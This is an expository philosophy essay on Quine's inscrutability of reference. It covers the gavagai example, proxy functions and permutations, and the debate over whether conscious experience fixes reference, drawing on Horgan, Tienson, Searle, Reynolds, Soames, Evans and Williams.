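# Whether Conscious Experience Fixes Reference Where Behaviour and Physical Facts Do Not

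## What it means for reference to be inscrutable

The inscrutability of reference is the thesis that no fact settles which of several things a word stands for. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued for it from the 1960s onward, and Hilary Putnam later reached a similar conclusion using mathematical logic. In their view, everything a speaker says and does is compatible with many assignments of objects to the speaker's words. Some philosophers reply that this leaves out the speaker's conscious experience, which they say settles what the outward facts leave open.

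Most of the discussion starts from an example in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a provisional translation. Quine (1968), replying to Smart and other critics, thought this an easy guess, and further testing may well support it. But even if the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is in view and not otherwise, the word could apply to stages of rabbits, meaning brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to the ears, legs and other parts of rabbits while they stay attached. The speaker would agree in exactly the same situations. Quine wrote that a linguist who settles on whole, lasting rabbits is assuming that the speaker, like us, has a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. Pointing does not help, because anyone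 who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it.

The difficulty concerns "gavagai" as a term. As a complete one-word sentence, "Gavagai" goes with the presence of rabbits, which the linguist can establish by ordinary testing. The rival translations arise only when the linguist asks which objects the term applies to. Quine complained that one critic had failed to distinguish the sentence from the term.

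Reference is the relation between a word or mental state and the thing or things it stands for. "Paris" refers to a city, and "rabbit" refers to each rabbit. An interpretation assigns an object to every name in a language and a set of objects to every predicate, which gives every sentence a truth value. For example, "Flopsy is a rabbit" is true under an interpretation if the object assigned to "Flopsy" belongs to the set assigned to "is a rabbit". The linguist's records do not include phenomenal character, which is what it is like for a subject to be in a conscious state, such as feeling pain or seeing something red.

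### Two kinds of rival interpretation

Rabbits, their undetached parts and their stages are co-occurring candidates, meaning possible referents that are necessarily present together. An interpreter who takes a word to refer to one of the others instead of rabbits has to adjust the rest of the vocabulary to match. Horgan and Tienson (2002), philosophers of mind who reject Quine's conclusion, give an example in which the interpreter ascribes the thought that "collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets" instead of the thought that rabbits have tails. The ascribed thought is odd, but it is true in exactly the circumstances in which rabbits have tails.

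The other kind of rival comes from a permutation and doesn't depend on what is present. A permutation is a one-to-one mapping of the domain onto itself, where the domain is the whole collection of objects under discussion. If the domain contains just Flopsy the rabbit, Rover the dog, and Paris, one permutation sends Flopsy to Paris, Paris to Rover, and Rover to Flopsy. The rival interpretation reassigns every name and predicate accordingly.

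| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy" | Flopsy | Paris |
| "Rover" | Rover | Flopsy |
| "Paris" | Paris | Rover |
| "is a rabbit" | the set containing Flopsy | the set containing Paris |
| "is a city" | the set containing Paris | the set containing Rover |

"Flopsy is a rabbit" was true because Flopsy belongs to the set originally assigned to "rabbit", and it is still true because Paris belongs to the new set. "Rover is a rabbit" is still false. In general, for a permutation π, an object *a* belongs to a set *S* exactly when π(*a*) belongs to the set of objects to which π maps the members of *S*. Changing the referents of names and predicates together therefore preserves the truth value of each sentence. The same holds for relations and for sentences with "every" and "some", because π is one-to-one and leaves no object out. Putnam built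 his argument on a general theorem of this sort. Quine used explicit one-to-one mappings, which he called proxy functions, to substitute one object for another.

An answer to one of these problems may not solve the other. Suppose that a word refers to whatever regularly causes people to use it. Paris does not cause anyone to say "Flopsy", so this rule seems to exclude the permuted interpretation (Putnam replied that "causes" is also open to reinterpretation). But it does not exclude the rabbit's ears and legs, which are present whenever the rabbit is. Suppose instead that words refer only to whole, enduring things. This rule excludes rabbit parts and rabbit stages, but it still allows a permutation that swaps Flopsy with Rover, since a dog is also whole and enduring.

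### Missing evidence and missing facts

If Quine is right that reference is inscrutable, even a being who knew every fact would find none that made one interpretation correct and its rivals incorrect. This differs from the ordinary sense of "inscrutable", which implies that something is hidden. Underdetermination is a weaker condition, which requires only that the available evidence fit several interpretations, one of which may still be correct.

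Evidence can fail to settle a question that has an answer. Suppose a coin fell from a ship in 1850, came to rest on the seabed with one face up, and has since corroded away. The surviving evidence fits heads and tails equally well, but the coin did land one way or the other. Similarly, a linguist whose notes fit both rabbits and undetached rabbit parts may simply be unable to find out which the speaker means.

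*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* distinguishes two ways in which a true account can have a rival that is incompatible with it but compatible with all the same possible evidence. The accounts are incompatible in that some sentence with a fixed interpretation is true on one and false on the other. The choice between them is merely underdetermined by the evidence if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. Quine thought rival theories in natural science were merely underdetermined. For example, we can describe space with a different geometry and compensate by supposing that bodies shrink and stretch as they move. No measurement would tell the two descriptions apart, since measuring rods are bodies too, but Quine still held that there is a fact about which is right. He thought the choice between rival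 accounts of what predicates denote was indeterminate.

The same paper corrects a common overstatement of Quine's view. He can accept that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, and that it would not have done so if people had spoken differently. But he denies that any fact makes English predicates denote things such as rabbits rather than what an equally good rival account says they denote.

Getting from missing evidence to a missing fact therefore takes an additional premise, about which facts there are. The inference runs:

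- All possible evidence about what speakers say and do fits both interpretation I and interpretation J.
- Any fact that made I correct rather than J would be a fact about what speakers say and do.
- So no fact makes I correct rather than J.

Without its middle premise, the argument shows only that we do not know what a word refers to. Quine supported that premise in the preface to *Word and Object* with the behaviourist claim that people learn language entirely from publicly available cues, so only their dispositions to respond overtly to observable stimulation can justify matching one meaning with another. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes the same two stages. First, "rabbit" can be taken to refer to rabbits, their temporal slices or their undetached parts with little effect on which sentences count as true. Quine then concludes, in his "argument from below", that there is no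 fact of the matter about which of these it refers to. Someone who thinks that brains, causal histories or experiences contribute further facts can accept every rival translation and still reject the conclusion.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Quine allowed tentative theories in physics but not in linguistics. Quine replied that all possible data underdetermine both physics and translation, but that the parallel fails because there is nothing higher or firmer than physics to appeal to. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* reads this as a physicalist position, on which all facts are physical facts and a complete inventory of them would still be compatible with rival accounts of denotation. This version of the middle premise is harder to escape than the behaviourist one because it already gives the interpreter all the facts about brains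 and causal histories. Conscious experience is then the obvious place to look for something more.

### Phenomenal intentionality

Graham, Horgan and Tienson's *Phenomenology, Intentionality, and the Unity of the Mind* describes intentionality as the feature of a mental state by which it is about or represents something other than itself. What the state represents is its content. Phenomenal intentionality is content that a state has because of its phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives the example of seeing a red cube. On this view, having an experience with exactly that character is enough by itself to represent a red cube.

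Horgan and Tienson state their thesis in terms of phenomenal duplicates, two creatures whose experience is exactly alike throughout their existence. They hold that any two possible phenomenal duplicates must share a certain pervasive kind of content, even if one of them is a brain in a vat. In other words, this content supervenes on experience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. For example, the average mark of a class supervenes on the individual marks, because the average cannot change unless some mark does, although marks can change without changing the average.

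The area of a square and the length of its side each supervene on the other, so supervenience alone does not establish what explains what. Horgan and Tienson make the stronger claim that mental states have this content *by virtue of* their phenomenal character. Bailey and Richards (2013) object that such determination requires a certain covariation between phenomenal states and contents, which the arguments for the thesis do not establish.

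Defenders of phenomenal intentionality disagree about how far it extends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most hold that all other intentionality derives at least partly from it. David Pitt holds that there is no other kind, and so does Angela Mendelovici in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). Galen Strawson, as quoted in Pautz's *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, appeals to an experience that belongs to thinking itself. He holds that this experience makes thought determinate when it occurs in a causal setting, and that it can do so without one when the thought is about the number 2.

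Not all proponents of phenomenal intentionality hold that experience fixes reference. Brian Loar, one of the first to use the term, argued that an isolated brain exactly like his own would have thoughts that *purport* to refer just as his do. But in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, he agreed with his opponents that what outward-directed thoughts in fact refer to depends on causal and social relations to the world. Pautz notes that those who take phenomenal character to be intrinsic to the thinker typically make a similar exception for content that can differ between internal duplicates. His examples include thoughts about natural kinds such as water or rabbits. On such a view, experience could at most rule out rabbit parts and stages as what "rabbit" refers to. The thinker's surroundings would still have to settle that the whole animals are rabbits and not another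 species that looks the same.

### The determinacy argument

George Graham, Horgan and Tienson use Quine's own examples to argue that experience must play this part. The argument appears in their chapter *Consciousness and intentionality* (2007), and Pautz reconstructs it in numbered steps. For reference it comes to this:

1. There are determinate facts about what people's words and thoughts refer to.
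2. The physical facts do not fix them.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, only phenomenal character can.
4. So phenomenal character fixes them.

Their own wording is about what people believe and mean. Drawing a conclusion about reference from this takes little further argument if the content of a thought settles which objects the thought is about, but it takes more for anyone who, like Loar, separates content from reference.

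Reference is determinate only if one interpretation is correct and the others are incorrect. It is not enough for one to come more naturally to us. Horgan and Graham regard determinacy of content as obvious, but Quine rejects it. Reference could also be determinate for some words and not for others. Pautz mentions the position that immediate perceptual beliefs are determinate while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are not. The argument can only assume determinacy, but the assumption is worth granting because it lets us ask what could account for determinacy.

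The claim that the physical facts do not fix reference goes much further than anything the gavagai case shows, because it covers brains, causal histories and evolutionary origins as well as behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one consideration in its favour, that a Martian who knew all the physical facts about the Earth could not tell whether we represent rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But this concerns what an observer could work out, and missing evidence is again different from missing facts. The physical facts might fix reference even if nobody could work out the reference from them. Pautz adds that physicalists have proposed many accounts of what fixes content, and that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute these one by one nor give a reason in principle why all must fail.

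"Physical" also needs a fairly narrow sense here. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains that, for Quine, physics is whatever science identifies the fundamental states of the world, and would have to include immaterial souls if there were any. Experience, if it were fundamental, would then count as physical, and the argument could not contrast it with the physical facts. The contrast makes sense if "physical" covers only facts that one can state without mentioning experience or aboutness, but premises 1 and 2 together then have an unwelcome consequence. Reference would not supervene on the physical, so two creatures could be physically identical and differ in what they refer to. Graham, Horgan and Tienson allow that their position may amount to dualism.

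The claim that only phenomenal character remains is an argument by elimination, so its list of alternatives must be complete. Pautz points out that the list omits the view that aboutness is a basic feature of the mind, explained by neither physics nor experience. He also thinks that sensory experience, together with the way a person's states function, could secure all the determinacy we have. This proposal still gives phenomenal character a role, so it is compatible with the third premise as worded here. But it conflicts with the view of Graham, Horgan and Tienson, who have in mind a special experience of thinking, over and above sensation and imagery.

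As Pautz states it, the conclusion is that for some phenomenal properties there is a unique content such that, necessarily, anyone who has the property has a conscious belief or desire with that content. Arguing by elimination does not explain how experience fixes that content. Horgan and Graham say that a detailed account is a task for the future. White is sympathetic to the programme, but finds its claims about determinacy "largely programmatic" so far in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*.

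The supporting example is nearly always the rabbit and its undetached parts. Horgan and Tienson maintain that thinking of a rabbit is a different experience from thinking of its undetached parts. Permuted interpretations are harder to rule out this way. Thinking of a rabbit no doubt feels different from thinking of Paris, but the permuted interpretation leaves the experience unchanged and assigns Paris to the thought that feels like thinking of a rabbit. To rule out that interpretation, the feel of the thought would have to determine, alone or together with the thinker's surroundings, which object the thought is about.

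## Quine's proxy functions and his behaviourist premise

Quine called the linguist's task in the gavagai example radical translation. The linguist has no dictionary or bilingual speaker to consult, only what people say and the circumstances in which they say it. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) thought this a meagre basis, but added that the native speakers had learned their language from nothing more.

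The linguist begins with observation sentences, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit", which any competent speaker on the scene will accept or reject at once. "Gavagai", used as a whole sentence, is another. If speakers assent to a compound sentence when, and only when, they assent to both of its parts, the linking word probably means "and". But most sentences are not closely tied to what is happening when they are spoken. The linguist has to cut these into recurring segments and guess at an English equivalent for each. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. One is to translate the term "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part".

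In *Word and Object*, Quine's linguist matches observation sentences by their stimulus meaning, the range of sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent or dissent. But two people do not share nerve endings, and Quine came to think that such anatomical differences should not matter to translation. In his later account, the linguist relies on empathy, imagining what he would say in the speaker's position. On this account, the only thoroughly factual matter is how well a translation manual works in conversation and negotiation.

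Two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers do but conflict with each other. Quine reserved the name "indeterminacy of translation" for conflicts over whole sentences, where the manuals give English translations that are not interchangeable. He regarded that thesis as controversial and thought it too wide-ranging for a real example. "Indeterminacy of reference", the name he came to prefer for inscrutability, is milder. The manuals differ about what individual words stand for, but the differences cancel out and leave the translation of the whole sentence unchanged. Quine called indeterminacy of reference "trivial and indisputable", because proxy functions supply as many examples as anyone could want.

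### Swapping London, Everest and the Moon

Quine used proxy functions in "Ontological Relativity" (1968) and again in *Pursuit of Truth*. A proxy function *f* is a one-to-one mapping defined over all the objects a theory is about. It is explicit, meaning that whenever we can specify an object *x*, we can also specify its proxy *f*(*x*). We then reinterpret each predicate as true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. In one of Quine's examples, the proxy of a cat called Tabitha is the whole cosmos minus Tabitha. The name "Tabitha" now stands for that remainder, and "is a cat" is true of anything that is the cosmos minus a cat.

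Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, works through a smaller example, which he takes from Robert Kirk. Let *f* send London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the Moon, the Moon to London, and everything else to itself. The inverse of *f* undoes the swap, so it takes Mount Everest back to London. The sentence "London is foggy" then works as follows:

1. "London" refers to *f*(London), which is Mount Everest.
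2. "Is foggy" is true of an object if and only if the *f*-inverse of that object is foggy.
3. A name followed by a predicate makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
4. So "London is foggy" is true exactly when *f*(London) has a foggy *f*-inverse.
5. The *f*-inverse of *f*(London) is London, so "London is foggy" is true if and only if London is foggy.

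Mount Everest satisfies the reinterpreted predicate whenever there is fog in London, even if the mountain is clear. "Mount Everest is foggy" is now about the Moon, but it is still true exactly when there is fog on Everest. A speaker looking out at a foggy Thames will still say "London is foggy". Quine claimed more generally that such a reinterpretation preserves both the links between observation sentences and sensory stimulation and the logical connections between sentences.

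Quine granted that "rabbit" would still call up images of rabbits after we had reinterpreted it to denote their cosmic complements. He thought these associations had been indispensable in learning the word and in forming our picture of the world, but that they gave no empirical reason to reject the reinterpretation. Anyone who holds that experience fixes reference therefore has to explain why Quine was wrong to set experience aside.

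### What the premise rules out

A proxy function shows at most that two assignments of objects fit the same behaviour. Quine needs a further premise to conclude that neither is uniquely correct. He writes that there is nothing in linguistic meaning "beyond what is to be gleaned from overt behavior ...". He thinks psychologists may choose whether to be behaviourists but linguists may not, because each of us learns a language by observing what other people say and having them correct our own attempts. If our remarks and reactions pass whenever others can check them, we count as masters of the language, whatever else goes on in our minds.

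This shows that teachers cannot correct a difference that never appears in behaviour, but not that no such difference exists, so Quine still needs a reason to think that public behaviour alone determines reference.

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds that reason in what Quine takes claims about reference to mean. If "Smith's word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" described a hidden relation in nature, rival hypotheses that fit all the behaviour would show only underdetermination, as they do in natural science. For Quine, though, the sentence means that an adequate translation manual pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit". If another adequate manual pairs it with our word "cabbage", then on this view someone who knows about both manuals has no further question to ask about what Smith *really* refers to.

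George separates this view, which he calls the relativity of reference, from the claim that there are many adequate manuals. Quine argued for the claim about manuals but largely assumed the relativity. Ostien (1977), who was sympathetic to Quine, had made a similar complaint in *Beyond Truth and Reference*. Quine wanted philosophy to be continuous with science, and he drew on research into learning when he discussed how children come to talk about objects. But when he declared that there was no fact of the matter about reference, Ostien found no empirical result that bore on the conclusion, and Quine's naturalism served only as a rule about what to admit as evidence.

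Even the behaviour is harder to describe than Quine supposed. Assent has to be observable to count as public evidence, so it cannot be an inner act of agreement. Quine once suggested identifying it with a pattern of activated fibres in the motor muscles, but as George points out, nobody observes those in an ordinary conversation. Soames (1999), in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference*, adds that assent and dissent appear to be intentional. To assent is to accept a sentence as true, and people sometimes politely withhold assent from a sentence they believe. Facts about assent may therefore not be purely behavioural, in which case a behaviourist who needs them is relying on some of the intentional facts he meant to avoid.

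### Adding the rest of the physical facts

A critic might drop the behaviourist premise and still hold that all facts are physical. The facts that settle reference could then include the state of the speaker's brain, or the history of the word. Soames holds that reference depends partly on how present speakers are related to earlier ones and on the circumstances in which people introduced words. Quine answered that rival translation manuals would all fit even a complete account of the physical facts.

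Quine argues for this answer only briefly in *Pursuit of Truth*. He says that semantics can be right or wrong only about dispositions to observable behaviour, and refers back to his discussion of language learning. But this restates the behaviourist premise, so it cannot persuade a critic who rejects that premise and wants to know why facts about the brain should not count.

In the book's one consideration about brains, Quine compares speakers of a language to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape, although their twigs and branches grow differently inside. People whose nerves are differently connected can share a language, so no single pattern of connections can explain why everyone's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. But each person's brain, together with its history, might still be enough to fix what that person refers to, just as clocks with different mechanisms each keep time because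 of their own mechanism.

Soames also discusses Michael Friedman, who in 1975 interpreted Quine's thesis as the claim that theories of translation do not reduce to physics. A theory reduces to physics, roughly, if we can pair each of its predicates with a physical description that is true of the same things and then derive the theory from the physical truths. Friedman concluded that Quine had given no compelling argument that translation fails this test. Soames agrees, but thinks the conclusion is understated. Quine's view that the physical facts do not determine translation may still be true, but a defender of phenomenal intentionality who uses it as a premise must support it in another way.

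### Reference in one's own language

If reference is inscrutable in a foreign language, it is hard to see why it should be any clearer in one's own. Quine described how to produce rival interpretations of English in English by translating a sentence into the foreign language with one manual and back with a conflicting one. Proxy functions give the same result more directly. The conclusion seems disastrous when applied to oneself, since Quine also insists that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

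George sharpens the apparent conflict by imagining that Quine's neighbour Smith speaks English exactly as Quine does. Quine says we may correctly interpret Smith's "rabbit" as referring to something other than rabbits. Smith can say the same about Quine's word, on the same evidence. Yet Quine claims no special insight into his own case, because he holds that any private intentions to refer are irrelevant.

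Quine answers that we ordinarily take our own language at face value rather than translate it. "Rabbit" denotes rabbits, he says, "whatever *they* are", and "Boston" designates Boston. As George explains it, accepting such sentences is part of being at home in a language, and every inquiry has to start from a language the inquirer is at home in. Quine can imagine being Smith and translating "rabbit", as spoken by a man named Quine, into "cabbage". But he would then be using Smith's language at face value, and if we asked what he meant by "cabbage", he would answer "Cabbages, of course!" There is no standpoint outside every language from which he could find his own words indeterminate.

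This removes the contradiction but leaves us with little knowledge. The sentence "'London' refers to London" is true on the ordinary interpretation, but it is also true when "London" stands for Mount Everest, provided that we reinterpret "refers" along with everything else. So a speaker's acceptance of the sentence does not favour the city over the mountain. Soames objects that Quine has also changed the subject when it comes to other people's words. When I say that Maria's word refers to rabbits, I am not talking about my language or a manual I have adopted, since what I say could have been true even if I had never existed. Soames concludes that Quine is best read as replacing our ordinary notion of reference rather than analysing it.

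### Whether proxies really leave the evidence unchanged

Reynolds asks whether proxy translations pass the tests that Quine himself set for translation, leaving aside the familiar objection that reference depends on causes. Quine seems to argue that any evidence for reference must also be evidence for translation. If so, when two schemes of reference produce equally good translations, no evidence can favour either.

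Swapping London, Everest and the Moon yields two translations of "London is foggy". Step 4 gives the clumsy "*f*(London) has a foggy *f*-inverse". Step 5 adds a principle about how *f* works, as John Wallace proposed, and gives plain "London is foggy". Adding the principle does not stop us deriving the clumsy sentence, so a translator who adopts the swapped scheme is committed to both. Quine therefore needs the clumsy translation to be as good as the plain one.

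Suppose a speaker came across convincing but misleading evidence that Mount Everest never existed. On seeing fog in London, she would still assent to "London is foggy". She would not assent to "*f*(London) has a foggy *f*-inverse", because she would take "*f*(London)" to refer to nothing. The two sentences have the same truth value, but they differ in which stimulations lead people to assent to them, and Quine's test concerns those stimulations.

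Two possible amendments do not repair this. The first uses Putnam's way of defining proxy functions, which guarantees that the two translations have the same truth value in every possible world. Reynolds applies it to the example by making the swap only in worlds where London, Everest and the Moon all exist. But a speaker who has stopped believing in Everest will also have stopped believing that the translations are equivalent. The second amendment replaces names with predicates, as Quine did in his preferred notation for science. This fails because someone who thinks that "*f*(London)" names nothing will also deny that anything uniquely satisfies the corresponding predicate.

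Another possibility is to choose proxies whose existence nobody doubts. Reynolds considers a function that sends London to the number 1, Everest to 2 and the Moon to 3, and moves each natural number *n* up to *n* + 3 to make room. Most philosophers think sensory evidence could not count against the existence of the number 1, but Quine held that mathematics shares in the empirical content of the sciences that use it, and that we might revise it as a last resort. Argument has also led some philosophers to stop believing in numbers. Even if the amendment works, it supports only the claim that "London" refers either to London or to something whose existence no experience could properly lead us to doubt, which is much weaker than the original claim that it might refer to anything at all.

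The most promising repair makes the definition conditional. Let *f*(London) be Mount Everest if Everest exists, and London otherwise. A speaker who loses her belief in Everest will then think that "*f*(London)" refers to London, so she will still assent to both translations. Reynolds grants for the sake of argument that some such device matches the stimulations, and turns to Quine's other kind of evidence, the inferences that connect sentences. People infer from "London is foggy" that something is London and that something is foggy. They can also infer from the proxy translation that something is *f*(London). Speakers of the original language don't draw that inference from their own sentence, so the translation changes the logical connections.

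An obvious reply, which Reynolds credits to Alexander George, is that the same mismatch would occur if *f* were the identity function, which maps everything to itself. "*f*(London)" would then refer to London, as it should, and the translation would still license the additional inferences. So the mismatch has nothing to do with reference. Reynolds accepts that the mismatch does not show the reference scheme to be wrong. But Quine argued that the reference schemes are equally good because the translations are, and the translations are not equally good. To rescue the argument, he would have to separate evidence about reference from evidence about translation, which fits badly with his view that whole sentences are the smallest units of language directly connected with evidence.

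Reynolds has therefore blocked Quine's argument for inscrutability without showing that behaviour favours London over Everest. The reply about the identity function suggests that the problem may lie in the wording of the translations. If so, someone could still defend the swapped scheme on other grounds. A defender could also use a proxy function to reinterpret Reynolds's objection. Reynolds thinks this might fend off attacks on the thesis but cannot persuade anyone who does not already find the reinterpretations acceptable.

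The objection about stimulation is also weak in the gavagai case. It depends on evidence against the existence of Everest that is not also evidence against the existence of London. But nobody could have evidence that there are no undetached rabbit parts without having evidence that there are no rabbits.

### Knowing in one's own case

Seven years before Reynolds's paper, the American philosopher John Searle attacked the behaviourist premise itself. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, Searle (2010) says that Quine allows a theory of meaning to include only patterns of stimulation at the nerve endings and the sounds that a speaker is disposed to make in response. No consciousness, thought or inner meaning is supposed to come between them. On those terms, nothing distinguishes a speaker who means *rabbit* from one who means *undetached rabbit part*.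 But each of us knows in our own case that these meanings differ, and which of them we mean. Searle concludes that Quine has reduced linguistic behaviourism to absurdity.

Quine replied to this kind of charge in *Pursuit of Truth*, without naming Searle. He agreed that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism but denied that this was absurd. He can also accept much of what Searle says. Within English, Quine takes "rabbit" to denote rabbits and "undetached rabbit part" to denote undetached rabbit parts, and he agrees that a rabbit is not one of its parts. English speakers also use the two terms differently, for example when they count. If a speaker knows no more than this about the two terms, then Quine knows as much as the speaker does.

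Searle needs the speaker to know something stronger, namely that a translator who chose rabbit parts would be mistaken even if the translation fitted everything the speaker was disposed to say, including what he says when he counts. Quine denies that anyone knows this, and Searle has no independent proof of it, so to some extent the two sides are simply asserting opposite things. But Searle starts with an advantage, because most people are far more confident that they mean rabbits than they are of any theory of what linguistic meaning consists in, and Quine's argument from how children learn to talk is not strong enough to overturn that confidence. Soames makes a related point about physics. We obviously know what our words mean, and it is quite implausible that we know it by deducing it from physical truths, so our inability to make that deduction is a poor reason to doubt that we mean what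 we think we do.

If Searle is right, public behaviour does not settle every fact about meaning, but it does not follow that conscious experience settles the rest. A woman knows her own name without looking it up, but it is her name because her parents chose it and other people use it. Similarly, a speaker may know immediately that she means rabbits, even if her brain, her past dealings with rabbits or her community's practice makes this true. To defend phenomenal intentionality on the basis of Searle's objection, one would have to show that meaning *rabbit* and meaning *rabbit part* differ in what they are like for the speaker, and that this difference fixes the word's reference.

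## Identity, counting and plurals as a test between wholes and parts

Someone who uses "gavagai" to mean rabbits ought to count differently from someone who uses it to mean undetached rabbit parts, because a single rabbit has many parts. If "gavagai" applies to each part, a clearing with one rabbit in it contains many gavagais. A linguist who knew how to ask "How many?" could then tell the two meanings apart without knowing anything about the speaker's experience.

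Suppose one rabbit is sitting in a clearing. The linguist points to its ear with one hand and its hind foot with the other, and asks some questions. A minute later she points to the ear again. If we take her questions at face value, the true answers are these:

| Question | "Gavagai" applies to whole rabbits | To undetached parts | To momentary stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many gavagais are there at this moment? | One | Very many | One |
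| Is it one gavagai or several? | One | Several | One |
| Is this gavagai (the ear) the same one as that (the foot)? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is this gavagai the same one as a minute ago? | Yes | Yes, for the same part | No |

A speaker who answers the four questions "one", "one", "yes" and "yes" seems to mean whole rabbits. The same answers also fit another of Quine's candidates, the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. That candidate fails if the speaker says "two" when a second rabbit arrives, because there is still only one such object.

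Quine himself suggested questions of this kind and agreed that they would succeed where pointing fails, but to ask them the linguist must already know which native expressions mean "same", "one" and "several". These expressions, along with plurals, articles and pronouns, belong to the apparatus of individuation, which a language uses to count things and re-identify them. Quine thought that the linguist has to translate the apparatus and the nouns together, since neither can be translated independently of the other. Observation can show that a speaker finds two things alike, but that doesn't show that the speaker counts them as one thing, since two separate ears can be very alike.

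Gibson lists "no entity without identity" among Quine's principles in *Quine on Matters Ontological*. Roughly, we can speak of a kind of thing only if there is a standard for when we have the same one again. So a linguist who decides what gavagais are also decides what counts as the same gavagai, and an unusual answer to one question can compensate for an unusual answer to the other.

### Retranslating "same" and "two"

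Suppose a linguist insists on translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". She can make the speaker's answers true by translating the native expression for "is the same as" as "belongs with", where one part belongs with another if both are parts of the same rabbit. Here is how the change affects two sentences.

1. The ordinary translation of the first is "This rabbit is the same as that one." The adjusted translation is "This rabbit part belongs with that one." If the linguist points to the ear and foot of one animal, both are true. If she points to the ear of one rabbit and the foot of another, both are false.
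2. The ordinary translation of the second is "There are exactly two rabbits here." Spelled out with identity, this means that there is a rabbit *x* and a rabbit *y*, that *x* is not the same as *y*, and that every rabbit here is the same as *x* or the same as *y*. The adjusted translation is "There is a rabbit part *x* and a rabbit part *y*, *x* does not belong with *y*, and every rabbit part here belongs with *x* or with *y*."

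The adjusted version of the second sentence is true when there are two rabbits, since *x* can be an ear of one and *y* the tail of the other. It is false when there is only one, because all the parts belong together, and when there are three, because the third rabbit's parts belong with neither *x* nor *y*. In effect, "belongs with" sorts the parts into one group per rabbit, and the adjusted number words give the number of groups. The plural works the same way if it signals that there are parts that do not all belong together.

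However, "belongs with" does not satisfy the laws of identity. If this is the same thing as that, whatever is true of this is true of that. The rabbit's ear belongs with its foot, but the ear is above the grass and the foot is not. Yet if speakers accept that this gavagai is the same as that one, and that the second is above the grass, they will infer that the first is too. To keep such inferences valid, the linguist has to retranslate "is above the grass" so that it applies to all of a rabbit's parts or to none.

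The adjustment therefore spreads from a few small words to the adjectives and verbs. In an example from Richard (2020, first published in 1997), the German word for cats is taken to refer to undetached cat parts, so the verb for running has to apply to undetached parts of things that run. The German sentence for "A cat is running" is still true exactly when a cat is running.

"Belongs with" also needs a different meaning for different nouns. Two rabbit parts belong together if they are parts of the same rabbit, and two house parts if they are parts of the same house. Without this kind of restriction, a rabbit's ear would belong with the door of its hutch, since both are parts of the same farm. The native language may have one word for "same" where the adjusted translation needs a long list of meanings.

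Retranslation is easier to defend when the rival candidates are stages. Williams considers a rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch. If "rabbit" applies to instantaneous stages, infinitely many of them occupy the hutch that day, though we would say there was one rabbit. Williams's Quinean counts using a relation that holds between stages of the same rabbit, rather than identity, and so gets the answer "one". If Flopsy occupies the hutch in the morning and Mopsy in the afternoon, this method correctly gives "two". Some metaphysicians, including Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley, believe that ordinary objects are momentary stages, and Sider also replaces strict identity with another relation when he counts over a period of time.

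The substitute differs from identity in at least one strange case. Suppose Mopsy splits in two like an amoeba. A stage from before the split is related to the later stages of both rabbits, but the later stages of one rabbit are not related to those of the other. On one way of spelling out the number words, it is then true that there was exactly one rabbit in the hutch and also true that there were exactly two. Williams finds this rather appealing, since it is hard to know how to count things that split. Real rabbits do not split, so their owners' answers will not reveal which relation the owners are using.

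### White gavagais

Retranslating "same" does nothing for phrases in which the word doesn't occur. In "Identity and Predication" (1975), the British philosopher Gareth Evans pressed this point with compounds such as "white gavagai". Speakers will accept the phrase when a white rabbit is in view, but not when the rabbit is brown with one white foot. If "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, what does the native word for "white" apply to? As Williams sets out the argument, there are three proposals, and each fails:

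- "White" applies to all and only white things. The white foot of a brown rabbit is then both white and a gavagai, so speakers ought to accept "white gavagai" when they do not.
- "White" applies to all and only the parts of white rabbits. This gives the right result for "white gavagai" and the wrong one for "white house".
- "White" applies to all and only the parts of white things. Rabbits and houses now both seem to come out right, but the brown rabbit's foot is a white thing, so its parts count as white gavagais, and the original problem returns.

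Evans also complained more generally that Quine overlooked simplicity as a constraint on theories of a language. He held that a noun should apply to things whose boundaries its speakers are sensitive to. Someone who withholds "white gavagai" until the white covers the whole animal evidently attends to where the animal ends. But Evans conceded that he had tested only some proposals and could not guarantee that no other would work.

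In 1997, Crispin Wright suggested an interpretation on which "white", like "here", applies to different things in different contexts. Williams works this out in detail for the smallest parts of a rabbit. A part counts as white if it and all the parts that belong with it together have a white outer surface, and the noun under discussion determines which parts belong with it. A tiny part of a brown rabbit's white foot does not count as white when the conversation is about rabbits, because it belongs with the rest of the animal, which is mostly brown. It does count as white when the conversation is about feet, since it then belongs only with the rest of the foot.

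This avoids all three of Evans's difficulties, but it makes almost every predicate depend on context, which has odd results. A tiny part of the white ear of a black rabbit is white all over when we are discussing ears and mostly black when we are discussing rabbits, so it should be possible to say truly that something is both white all over and mostly black. Williams replies that other theories have to accept sentences just as odd. Suppose a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that is millions of years old. On the view that ordinary objects are momentary stages, the present statue and the present lump are the same stage, so its age has to depend on whether we are thinking of it as a statue or as clay.

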